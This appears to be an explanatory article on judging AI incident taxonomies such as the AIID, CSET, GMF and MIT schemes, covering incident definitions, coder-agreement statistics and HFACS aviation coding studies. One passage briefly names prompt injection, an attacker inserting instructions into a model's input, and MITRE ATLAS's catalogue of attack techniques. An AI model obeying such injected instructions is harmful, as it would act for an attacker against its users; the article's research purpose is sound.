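# How to tell whether an AI incident taxonomy is any good

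## What incident taxonomies are for and how they can be judged

An incident taxonomy is a defined set of categories, with rules for applying them, that people use to sort accidents, failures and near misses by cause, harm, severity or some other property. Aviation and healthcare have used such schemes for decades, but the best-known ones for artificial intelligence date from 2021 or later.

Incident taxonomies are meant to turn written reports into counts. Airline pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and most of what a safety analyst wants to know is in a short free-text narrative. Someone has to read each narrative and classify what went wrong before anyone can tell which problems are common. The American Institutes for Research's *A Review of Selected Aviation Human Factors Taxonomies* describes a plan for these reports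 in which the airline counts the causes, chooses training or other measures to address the most pressing ones, and compares the counts from before and after. But if two analysts would put the same narrative in different categories, a fall in one category's count may mean only that a different analyst read the reports.

### One crash, filed three ways

One night in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI incidents that hosts several taxonomies. By September 2026, the incident numbers on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697.

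Software classified the cause of the crash with three labels from a scheme developed at MIT: "AI" for the responsible entity, "unintentional" for the intent and "post-deployment" for the timing. The "AI" label is defensible, because Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported from the federal investigators' documents that the car's programming did not allow for jaywalkers. But police said that the safety driver had been streaming a television show before the crash, and the MIT definition of a human cause includes improper use of an AI system. A careful coder (the person or language model that assigns the categories) could reasonably have chosen "human" instead.

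The case is easy to classify by type of harm. It falls under harm to physical health or safety, a category in the taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

The severity scale in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, the first edition of the CSET scheme, runs from negligible through minor, moderate and severe to critical. An injury without a death is moderate, and the death of a small number of people is severe, so by the wording this crash is severe. But coders have not always followed the wording. People died in eight of the 100 incidents in that edition, yet only six incidents are rated "severe", and the other counts leave room for at most one "critical". At least one fatal incident must therefore be rated lower or "unclear". The scale also gives a narrow escape from death the same rating as a death, so a car that stops just short of a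 pedestrian could be severe too.

### The schemes in use

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the framework behind the current CSET harm taxonomy, which grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 AIID incidents. The framework separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological damage, partly to help coders agree. A third party can verify a broken arm, but reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm occurred. An "Other" category covers anything that fits nowhere else.

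Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) sorts incidents by technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, start from the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear from news reports, and work towards what probably went wrong inside it. Their worked example is a Facebook post in which a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal was translation. Earlier translation incidents and expert knowledge suggest that its method was a neural network and that it failed because its training data was biased and limited. Since outsiders seldom know the exact cause, each label is also marked "known" or "potential". In the first batch of incidents, about half the labels were of each kind.

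Both MIT taxonomies come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from various sources. The causal taxonomy consists of the three fields in the Uber example: entity, intent and timing. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation or misuse by malicious actors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of subdomains at 24, while the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page still has an older list of 23. Sidhu and colleagues group the domain taxonomy with schemes that sort by harm, but some of its categories name a failing without specifying the harm. The Uber crash, for example, is under "lack of capability or robustness". MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project in which a language model files AIID reports under these categories and rates their severity on a scale derived from CSET's. The project's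 own page, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, describes a five-step scale with added quantifiable criteria, and lists ten types of harm.

Incident taxonomies classify recorded events, whereas the threat taxonomies used in computer security classify what could go wrong or what an attacker could do, and are drawn up largely from expert judgement. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models, including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on machine learning by criteria such as the attacker's goal and knowledge.

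The difference between threat taxonomies and incident taxonomies matters when a category is empty. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) points out that the vulnerabilities of AI models are often well known, while their practical exploitation is not. A threat category with no recorded incidents may describe a harm that hasn't happened yet or one that goes unreported, and neither is a reason to delete it. In an incident taxonomy, a category that stays empty year after year is mostly clutter. The MIT taxonomies are based on foreseen risks, but people now use them to classify past events. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's open problems.

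### What counts as an incident

Anyone sorting incidents must first decide what counts as one, and the main collections define the term differently. They differ most sharply over near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "incident" only for actual harm. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines potential harm as a "hazard". The OECD applies the same rule in its monitor of news reports. At a museum in Hubei, China, a humanoid robot giving a martial arts display kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) classifies this as an incident because the harm had materialised.

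Suppose a parent had pulled the girl out of the way in time. Under the OECD's terms, the event would then be a hazard rather than an incident. It would still be an incident in the AIID, which includes alleged harm and "near harm". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near harm as a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm had something outside the system not intervened. If the robot's own sensors had stopped the kick, the AIID's editors would usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard had worked. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), uses a definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. It requires that an event become public, take the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and cause harm or "potentially" cause it. The girl's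 rescue might qualify there, depending on how much publicity and disruption it caused.

The terms also conflict in smaller ways. In Hoffmann and Frase's framework, a near miss is one kind of "harm issue". In the AIID, an "issue" is a harm or near harm that has yet to occur or come to light, and a near miss that has already happened is an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Legislators have since added their own definitions for compulsory reporting.

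CSET's coders recorded whether harm had occurred in each of the 100 incidents in their first edition. They found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44. A rule that admits only realised harm would therefore exclude 15 of these incidents and leave 44 to the judgement of whoever applies it. As a result, two databases can report different totals or trends even when their coders agree on what happened.

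### Three criteria from psychology

Aviation researchers asked what makes a taxonomy good well before anyone asked it about AI, and they borrowed their criteria from psychology. The psychologist Edwin Fleishman and colleagues including Marilyn Quaintance had proposed judging classifications of human performance by their internal validity, external validity and usefulness. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an Additional Level of Granularity*, applied these criteria to a military version of HFACS, aviation's most studied taxonomy of the human causes of accidents, and noted that there was no standard method for evaluating a taxonomy.

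Internal validity concerns how the scheme is built. For O'Connor, it means that the scheme is logically organised, has no more categories than necessary, and should be usable reliably by novices after little training. O'Connor tested this by having 123 naval aviators on a safety course code one of two real mishaps and measuring how far they agreed. Krokos and Baker (2005), who built a scheme for ASAP reports in *Development of a Taxonomy of Causal Contributors*, defined internal validity more broadly. They wanted categories to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and to cluster statistically.

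External validity is how well a taxonomy does what its makers designed it to do. The military scheme was supposed to capture the human causes of a mishap accurately, so O'Connor compared the aviators' codes with reference labels that two experts had agreed on. Krokos and Baker mention cross-validation and the ability to fill gaps in knowledge.

For Krokos and Baker, usefulness covers better communication, efficient use of resources, solutions to practical problems and acceptance by users. O'Connor did not test it separately, reasoning that nobody can track trends with unreliable or inaccurate codes. Usefulness does require reliable and accurate codes, but they are not enough, because an airline may code all its mishaps consistently and correctly and still not know what to change.

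Other tests of taxonomies have plainer names that do not correspond exactly to Fleishman's criteria. Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or one coder at different times, assign the same categories to the same incident. It belongs under internal validity. Coverage is the share of relevant incidents for which the taxonomy has a fitting and informative category. Whether a list of categories is exhaustive depends on which incidents occur, so inspecting the list cannot settle it, although Krokos and Baker treat exhaustiveness as an internal matter. Predictive use means using classified incidents to anticipate later accidents or to choose measures that reduce them. It is the most demanding form of usefulness, and the plan for the pilots' reports relied on it.

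### Why a pass on one test does not carry over

Coders can agree almost perfectly on a category that is of little use. In the AIID's counts for the MIT causal taxonomy, 958 of 988 incidents have the timing "post-deployment", as you would expect in a collection made up largely of news about deployed systems. Two coders who assigned timing labels at random in those proportions would agree about 94% of the time. Researchers correct for this with kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, but even with a perfect kappa, the timing field would have the same value for 97% of incidents.

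A taxonomy that tries to cover everything can end up with categories that overlap. Krokos and Baker began by collecting every causal factor that recurred in incident reports, textbooks and theories of human error, about 300 in all. The experts who reviewed the list found it unwieldy. It had separate entries for an air traffic control communication error, an air traffic control miscommunication and air traffic control communication that was too fast, and a pilot reporting a misheard instruction could reasonably have chosen any of them. The team merged the duplicates and cut the list to 94.

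An "Other" category also makes any taxonomy complete, so coverage has to mean that each incident fits an *informative* category. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", yet the taxonomy would still be formally exhaustive.

The criteria conflict most over how much detail a taxonomy should have. Krokos and Baker judged HFACS too coarse to identify specific operational problems or suggest remedies. The US Department of Defense addressed that complaint by adding 147 fine-grained codes, but O'Connor's aviators then did not reach acceptable agreement on the codes that mattered most. Beaubien and Baker (2003) had anticipated this difficulty in *Toward a Generalized Human Factors Taxonomy for Classifying ASAP Incident Reports*. Their eight requirements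 include that a taxonomy be specific enough to help one airline solve its own problems and general enough to suit both regional and major carriers, and they admit that the hard part is deciding how much detail to include.

Which test matters most depends on what the counts are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses of incident reports, including surfacing new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurers. Someone looking for new risks needs coverage above all, and should pay most attention to the incidents filed under "Other". A regulator comparing this year with last year needs reliability, and can accept broad categories. Someone evaluating a safety measure or pricing an insurance policy needs categories that are related to what happens next, and agreement between coders is not enough to show that. ENISA, the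 European Union's cybersecurity agency, similarly says of computer-security incidents that it is not always possible to determine which classification is best, and that response teams with different needs often write their own.

A repository does not have to choose one taxonomy. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement. They argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them, whereas a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms can both be right about the same crash. Each taxonomy does need its own testing, since good agreement on types of harm is no evidence of good agreement on causes. According to the AIID's *List of taxonomies*, a taxonomy must be of "sufficient quality and completeness"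 to be included, but its contributor remains responsible for it.

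## How agreement between coders is measured

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and decide, for each one, whether an AI system leaked personal data. Both say yes to 2 reports, each says yes to 3 that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 92.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

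Raw agreement is the share of incidents on which the coders gave the same answer. Here it is 94%, but nearly all of that agreement is on incidents that neither coder thought involved a leak. The coders agreed on only 2 of the 8 incidents that at least one of them thought involved a leak.

Comparing totals would be even more misleading. Both coders found 5 leaks, so their totals match, but reliability depends on whether they coded each event the same way. *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, by Ross, Wallace and Davies, lists the use of correlations among the problems in measuring reliability. *The creation of a new minor event coding system*, by Davies, Wallace and colleagues, assessed an existing scheme for minor events in a British "high-consequence" industry. The scheme produced replicable data, but its causal inferences did not meet the normal statistical criteria in a reliability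 trial.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the matches that would occur by chance. Imagine that each coder kept the same number of yeses but handed them out at random. Both say yes 5% of the time, so they would agree on yes for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of incidents and on no for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. With Pₒ for observed agreement and Pₑ for chance agreement, the formula is:

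κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

The coders had 9.5 percentage points of room above chance and used only 3.5 of them.

Real data can look much like this. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 records of how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. Each record could have up to five labels from 32 categories of response. The four categories below all have raw agreement of about 97%, but their kappas range from 0.17 to 0.88.

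| Category | Both coders | One coder only | Neither | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest protections | 1 | 9 | 290 | 96.4% | 0.17 |
| Board structure and oversight | 8 | 10 | 282 | 91.7% | 0.60 |
| Staged deployment | 17 | 10 | 273 | 86.4% | 0.76 |
| Incident investigation | 46 | 10 | 244 | 71.8% | 0.88 |

The coders disagreed about nine or ten records in every row, which matters little when they agreed on the category 46 times but a great deal when they agreed on it only once.

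### Ordered scales, larger groups and multiple labels

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for severity. Coders who rate the Uber crash "severe" and "critical" are much closer to agreement than coders who rate it "severe" and "negligible". Weighted kappa therefore gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the ratings. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses the quadratic version for severity, which squares the distance to get the penalty. On a five-step scale, the penalty is 1 for neighbouring ratings and 16 for opposite ends. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

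This leniency can hide a consistent difference between coders. Suppose one coder spreads ratings evenly over the lowest four steps of the scale, and the other rates every incident one step higher. They never agree, yet their quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. The higher-rating coder would also count twice as many incidents as "severe" or worse. For ordered scales, it is therefore worth also reporting the share of exact matches, as MIT does.

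Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of coders, for ordered and unordered categories, and for incomplete data, so it suits projects where each volunteer codes only some of the incidents. For the data-leak example it gives about 0.37, the same as kappa.

When coders can give an incident several labels, the Jaccard index measures how far two sets of labels overlap. It is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number of distinct labels in either. If one coder chooses "fraud" and "misinformation" and another chooses "fraud" and "privacy", they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33. The index does not correct for agreement expected by chance. Averaging it over incidents gives each incident equal weight, whereas summing both counts across all incidents before dividing gives more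 weight to incidents with many labels.

The within-group index, rwg, suits a study in which a large group codes the same incident. It compares the variance of the group's answers, s², with the variance σ² that would result if everyone picked among the A possible answers at random, each with equal probability:

rwg = 1 − s² / σ², where σ² = (A² − 1) / 12

For a yes-or-no code, A is 2 and σ² is 0.25. If 70% of a large group say yes, the variance of their answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and rwg is 0.16. If 90% say yes, rwg is 0.64. It is 0 when the group splits evenly and 1 when everyone gives the same answer.

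The weak point of rwg is that it assumes a coder picking at random would say yes to half of all codes. Coders say yes far less often when the list has more than a hundred causes, most of which have nothing to do with the incident. Kappa, unlike rwg, takes account of how seldom coders say yes.

### Why an average over all categories is too high

Long lists of categories produce high average scores almost automatically. O'Connor, who had naval aviators use the 147 detailed codes of the military HFACS, points out that if weather, technology and medical conditions clearly played no part in a mishap, a coder can reject 35 codes immediately. Each of those codes then has an rwg close to 1. Suppose a group scored only 0.2 on ten codes that might apply and 1.0 on the other 137. The average would be 0.95, and adding codes for hazards that never occur would raise it further.

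Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most categories don't apply to a given record. Popchanovska and colleagues had two coders label 300 records using 32 categories, so each coder made 9,600 yes-or-no decisions. The coders agreed on 95% of these decisions, but each record could have at most five labels, so at least 27 of its 32 answers had to be no. The coders chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of the 300 records, and the Jaccard index over all their labels was 0.66.

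In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues tried to remove the inflation. They had 14 people with risk-management roles in outdoor education code ten incidents, using a list whose most detailed level had 325 causal factors. For each incident, they calculated rwg only for codes that at least one person had chosen. This is a clear improvement, but it is not enough, because rwg is still about 0.71 when one person chooses a code and the other 13 reject it.

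Goode and colleagues therefore also reported how many people had selected each code, which is needed to interpret the rwg scores. Their broad category "Instructor" had an average rwg of 0.77 and "Regulatory bodies" had 0.64, both of which look respectable. On average, 89% of the coders selected "Instructor" but only 21% selected "Regulatory bodies", so the group mostly agreed that instructors had contributed and that regulators had not.

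Kappa can also vary widely between categories. Popchanovska's two coders had an overall kappa of 0.76, but the values for individual categories ranged from 0.17 to 1.00. Someone who wants to know whether companies are tightening their conflict-of-interest rules will look at that one category, and the overall kappa doesn't show whether its coding is reliable. A reliability study should report its figures for each category, along with the number of incidents that both coders, only one coder and neither coder assigned to it.

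### Finding causes and classifying them

To code the causes of an incident, a coder first has to find the causal factors in a narrative and then choose a category for each. In the Uber crash, the coder must decide whether the car's programming, the safety driver's inattention and the company's supervision were all causes before categorizing them. An experimenter can skip the first step by giving every coder a finished list of factors.

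Measuring agreement only on the factors that both coders found makes a taxonomy look better than it is. Suppose two coders each find six factors in a report, but only four are the same, and each distinct factor gets its own category. If the coders classify the four shared factors identically, their agreement on classification is perfect. But their two lists share only four of eight categories, a Jaccard index of 0.5. An analyst who counts causes from narratives will be working with lists like these.

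The response study tested only classification. A language model had already extracted the responses from news articles, and the two human coders saw those extracts instead of the articles. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement figures do not show whether the extraction was complete. Another language model compared a sample of 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 87% of them faithful, but a list of faithful statements can still leave out something important. The sample tested for omissions only in the 26 articles where the first model had reported no response, and the first model was right about all 26.

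Goode and colleagues gave their coders both tasks, and the results were much messier. For one incident, the number of detailed codes per coder ranged from 7 to 67. Two coders account for much of the spread, one who usually chose very few codes and one who chose many. The coders had instructions not to go beyond the details in the reports, but some still speculated about the role of government and regulators. One blamed a lack of "enforceable standards" for every incident. A finished list of factors would have left no room for this disagreement.

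Other disagreements in the same study were about classification. When someone had used equipment incorrectly, coders could not agree whether the problem belonged under "Equipment" or "Participant". A better definition could fix that, but it would not help with a coder who sees a failure of regulation in every accident. That problem calls for a rule about how much to infer from a report. Measuring agreement on the two tasks separately can therefore show designers what to change, as well as giving a more accurate score.

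### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually describe kappas with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977:

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

The boundaries are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges. That study, of how consistently observers classify a type of broken arm, uses them because orthopaedic researchers know them well. The boundaries can also make a small difference look important. The data-leak category has so few cases that if coder B had said yes to one more of coder A's incidents, kappa would have risen from 0.37 ("fair") to 0.52 ("moderate").

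Labels such as "substantial" agreement become even vaguer when researchers apply them to measures other than kappa, because two studies can use the same label for different levels of agreement. O'Connor found no established criteria for rwg, so he borrowed the kappa scale's threshold of 0.6 for "substantial" agreement. Goode and colleagues thought this was too strict for a group of 14, since 13 of them would have to give the same answer, and used 0.45 instead.

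### The dispute over rare categories

Some statisticians think kappa is wrong when a category is rare. High raw agreement with low kappa is known as the kappa paradox, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes it as highly contradictory. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, say the paradox biases the estimate. Both works suggest statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 as an alternative.

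AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no category, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of yes answers, averaged across coders. This estimate can't exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can reach 1, which is Gwet's objection to kappa. In the data-leak example, π is 0.05, so estimated chance agreement falls from kappa's 90.5% to 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.93.

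The choice of measure matters with real data too. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied both measures to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which would move them from "moderate" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. According to the radiology review, however, it is inappropriate to use that scale for AC1 at all. The two measures also ranked some pairs of raters differently. One pair had a higher kappa than another (0.737 versus 0.600) but a lower AC1 (0.820 versus 0.840).

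Kappa depends on how common a category is. Suppose two coders each recognise 80% of the incidents that belong in a category and wrongly include 5% of those that do not, making their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.58 if half of all incidents belong in the category, but 0.18 if only 2% do, even though those two rates stay the same. This makes it hard to compare kappas from collections with different mixes of incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues deliberately included more records with rare labels, so the kappas for those labels are probably higher than a simple random sample would have given.

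But AC1 has a worse problem for anyone studying incidents. Suppose the two coders in the data-leak example each say yes to 3 incidents, but never to the same one. Their raw agreement is still 94%, because they both reject the other 94 incidents, and AC1 is again about 0.94, even though they have not agreed on a single leak. Kappa is much fairer here, at slightly below zero. A rare category may well be the one for deaths, so a measure that hardly changes when coders disagree about every case in it is of little use.

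A rare category can still have a high kappa. In the response study, both coders assigned "environmental impact management" to the same 10 records out of 300. Kappa was 1, the maximum, even though chance agreement was 94%. The low kappa for conflict of interest reflects real disagreement about which records belonged there, although it is also imprecise because there were so few cases.

Wallace and Ross, who write about safety taxonomies, consider the common reliability coefficients problematic and prefer simple conditional probabilities, which would avoid much of this argument. In the data-leak example, coder B says yes 40% of the time when coder A says yes, and no 97% of the time when A says no. If A's answers were reference labels, these figures would be B's sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity. They are easy to understand and immediately show that agreement is low on yes answers.

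For a rare category, the table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can calculate kappa, AC1 or conditional probabilities from it. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of military air traffic control, notes doubts about whether HFACS reliability studies are comparable, because of how researchers ran and reported them. Publishing the counts would at least remove differences that come from the choice of statistic.

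### Agreement after discussion, and agreement on the wrong answer

Reliability has to be measured from the labels that coders chose independently, because two coders who talk until they agree will reach 100% agreement however bad the taxonomy is. In MIT's pilot study, two reviewers classified ten incidents on their own, and MIT compared their answers. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which served as reference labels for judging language models.

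Discussion between coders is a sensible way to produce reference labels or clear up a confusing definition, but it does not measure agreement. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers independently coded 40 hospital investigations with the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS) and reached a kappa of 0.95 for the main type of incident. For the contributing factors, a single researcher coded each report, and the team met weekly to settle unclear cases. The meetings may have made the coding of contributing factors more consistent, but the kappa of 0.95 is not evidence that they did, because it covers only the incident type.

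A second coder who checks the first coder's work may accept a plausible label that they would probably not have chosen themselves, so this isn't an independent test either. In *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports*, for example, one coder grouped Swedish incident reports into themes, a second verified the result, and they resolved disagreements through discussion.

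Coders sometimes have to discuss a case as part of their job. For example, a naval aviation mishap is investigated by a board of at least five people, including a flight surgeon and an officer who knows aircraft maintenance. O'Connor notes that it is unclear how their discussion would affect reliability. Finding out would require giving the same mishap to two boards that work separately and comparing their conclusions.

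Independent coders can agree on the wrong label if they share a misunderstanding, so agreement does not show that the labels are valid, meaning correct. The coders in the response study received the names of the 32 categories but not their definitions. As Popchanovska and colleagues point out, the results show how consistently people interpret the names, not how closely the labels follow the definitions.

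One of their records concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as the killer of two of his sons. The language model used for coding labelled the record as a restriction of an AI system. That label was reasonable but wrong, because the restriction in the news article was Apple's suspension of its own news summary tool. A second coder working from the same list of extracted actions could easily have chosen the same label, and their agreement would have counted in the taxonomy's favour.

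Poor reliability limits validity. If each incident has one correct category and two coders disagree about 30% of incidents, at most one of them can be right about each disputed incident, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since two coders who always agree could both be wrong every time.

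## Coding experiments with aviation accidents

Researchers have tested the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) more often than most accident taxonomies, but have reached opposite conclusions about whether coders using it agree with one another. The conclusions differ largely because the researchers gave coders different tasks, asked for different amounts of detail and averaged the answers differently.

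### HFACS and the Defense Department's version

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann based HFACS on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents, in which the last person to act makes a mistake but managers and organisations have often created the conditions for it. HFACS has four levels and 19 categories.

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error, decision error, perceptual error, routine violation, exceptional violation |
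| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment, technological environment, adverse mental state, adverse physiological state, physical or mental limitations, communication and coordination, fitness for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violation |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process |

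A pilot who forgets to lower the landing gear makes a skill-based error, which involves no conscious choice. A pilot who decides to fly through a storm makes a decision error. If a supervisor had sent that pilot up without enough rest, the investigator could add "planned inappropriate operations" at the third level.

Coders agreed well in early trials. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports that three-person trials on military accidents gave kappas of 0.65 to 0.70 at first and 0.93 to 0.95 later, probably because the definitions had improved. Wiegmann and Shappell then had five people classify more than 6,000 causal factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. Beaubien and Baker objected that only HFACS's founders had run such studies.

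In 2005 the US military services agreed to use a common version, DOD-HFACS, for mishaps in the air, on the ground, at sea, in space and off duty. It keeps the four levels, rearranges the categories and adds 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes. "Skill-based errors", for example, has six nanocodes, including "checklist error" and "breakdown in visual scan".

### Two mishaps and 123 aviators

Most earlier studies had compared pairs of specially trained coders. O'Connor wanted to know how the codes would work for the people who would have to use them. The experiment involved 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers, a job that includes helping to coordinate mishap investigations. They had flown for the Navy or Marines for an average of 7.4 years. After two hours of practice with the codes, they did the coding as a graded assignment, working alone from written summaries. Fifty-eight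 coded a fixed-wing mishap and 65 coded a helicopter mishap.

At least half of the coders agreed on a code only seven times in the fixed-wing case. O'Connor used rwg, a within-group index that runs from 0 to 1, to measure agreement and treated 0.6 as acceptable.

| Code | Coders who chose it | rwg |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in visual scan | 77.6% | 0.29 |
| Checklist error | 70.7% | 0.16 |
| Channelized attention | 70.7% | 0.16 |
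| Leadership oversight inadequate | 63.8% | 0.06 |
| Decision-making during operations | 58.6% | 0.01 |
| Cognitive task oversaturation | 55.2% | 0 |
| Caution or warning ignored | 50.0% | 0 |

The rwg figure for "checklist error" is easy to check. Of the 58 coders, 41 (70.7%) chose it and 17 did not. The variance of their answers is 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.207, or 0.211 after the usual sample correction (multiplying by 58/57). Random answers would have a variance of 0.25, so rwg is 1 − 0.211/0.25 = 0.16.

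By the same arithmetic, a code needed agreement from 52 of the 58 coders, or about 90%, to reach the 0.6 threshold. None of the seven came close. But 72% of the codes that most coders rejected did reach it, since many of them were obviously irrelevant to the mishap.

The helicopter mishap produced somewhat better agreement. At least half the coders chose each of ten codes. Again, none reached 0.6, but inadequate command oversight got 0.56 with 57 of 65 votes, and one more vote would have put it above the threshold. Its score reflects a strict threshold more than confusion among the coders, whereas several of the fixed-wing codes split the coders almost evenly.

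O'Connor also compared the aviators' answers with those of two psychologists experienced in accident investigation. The psychologists thought 21 codes applied to the fixed-wing mishap. O'Connor reports that the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on six of these codes and significantly less often on eight. Agreement on the other seven did not differ significantly from chance.

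Even six is probably too many, and the true count could be as low as three. O'Connor reports 89.6% agreement on "program and policy risk assessment" and 74.1% on "task misprioritization", but neither is among the seven codes that at least half the coders chose. These percentages may be the shares of coders who rejected the codes rather than chose them. A third code, "inadequate leadership oversight", had 63.8% agreement, which gives a chi-square of 4.4 against an even split, below O'Connor's threshold of 6.63.

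For the helicopter mishap, the psychologists chose 26 codes, and the aviators significantly agreed on nine and significantly disagreed on nine.

When the two groups differed, the aviators may have missed causes or the psychologists may have read too much into a short summary, and it is hard to know which. The psychologists settled their list by consensus, and O'Connor does not report how often they agreed beforehand. O'Connor also could not describe the mishaps in print because they were real Navy cases, so readers cannot judge for themselves.

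O'Connor's explanation is that many codes overlap. The definition of "complacency", for instance, mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", and "overconfidence" is a separate code. In the helicopter case, the overlap did not make coders disagree, because they could choose as many codes as they liked. "Overconfidence" was chosen by 86% and "complacency" by 80%, so at least 66% must have chosen both. But an analyst counting causes would then count one attitude twice. Better evidence for O'Connor's explanation is that in categories where most coders had chosen some code, they tended to agree less about which of the other codes to reject.

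### More information and more discussion

A written summary gives coders less information than an investigation would, so O'Connor ran two further experiments with richer material. In one, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 military officers coded information from an interview with someone who had been in a dangerous aviation incident. The officers reached at least 50% agreement on 84.4% of the codes they did not select, but on only 22.5% of the codes they did select.

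The mean kappa was nevertheless 0.75, which is surprising because kappa is meant to correct for easy agreement on codes that hardly anyone chooses. Ergai calls the statistic "Kappa free", which suggests a version that calculates chance agreement from the number of possible answers rather than how often coders use each one. On yes-or-no codes, this version would have the same weakness as rwg, and a long list of irrelevant codes would inflate it.

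O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, tested whether coding is more reliable when a mishap board does it together. They divided 204 student safety officers into 30 simulated boards and gave each board the evidence from one of two mishaps. Agreement between boards reached 50% for 91.0% of the unselected codes but only 14.6% of the selected ones. The mishaps and evidence differed from those in the earlier experiments, so this does not show that boards are worse than individuals. Discussion may have increased agreement within each board, but boards still came to different conclusions about the causes of the same mishap.

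### Air traffic control

Two Australian studies of military air traffic control suggest that long lists of codes are only part of the problem. In the first, by Olsen and Shorrock (2010) and summarised by Ergai, 11 air traffic control officers coded two incident reports with the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. They agreed on 39.9% of categories and 19.8% of detailed codes. Four people also coded five reports twice, 4 to 20 months apart. Their second set of categories matched their first only 36% to 46% of the time, about as often as the officers' categories matched each other's.

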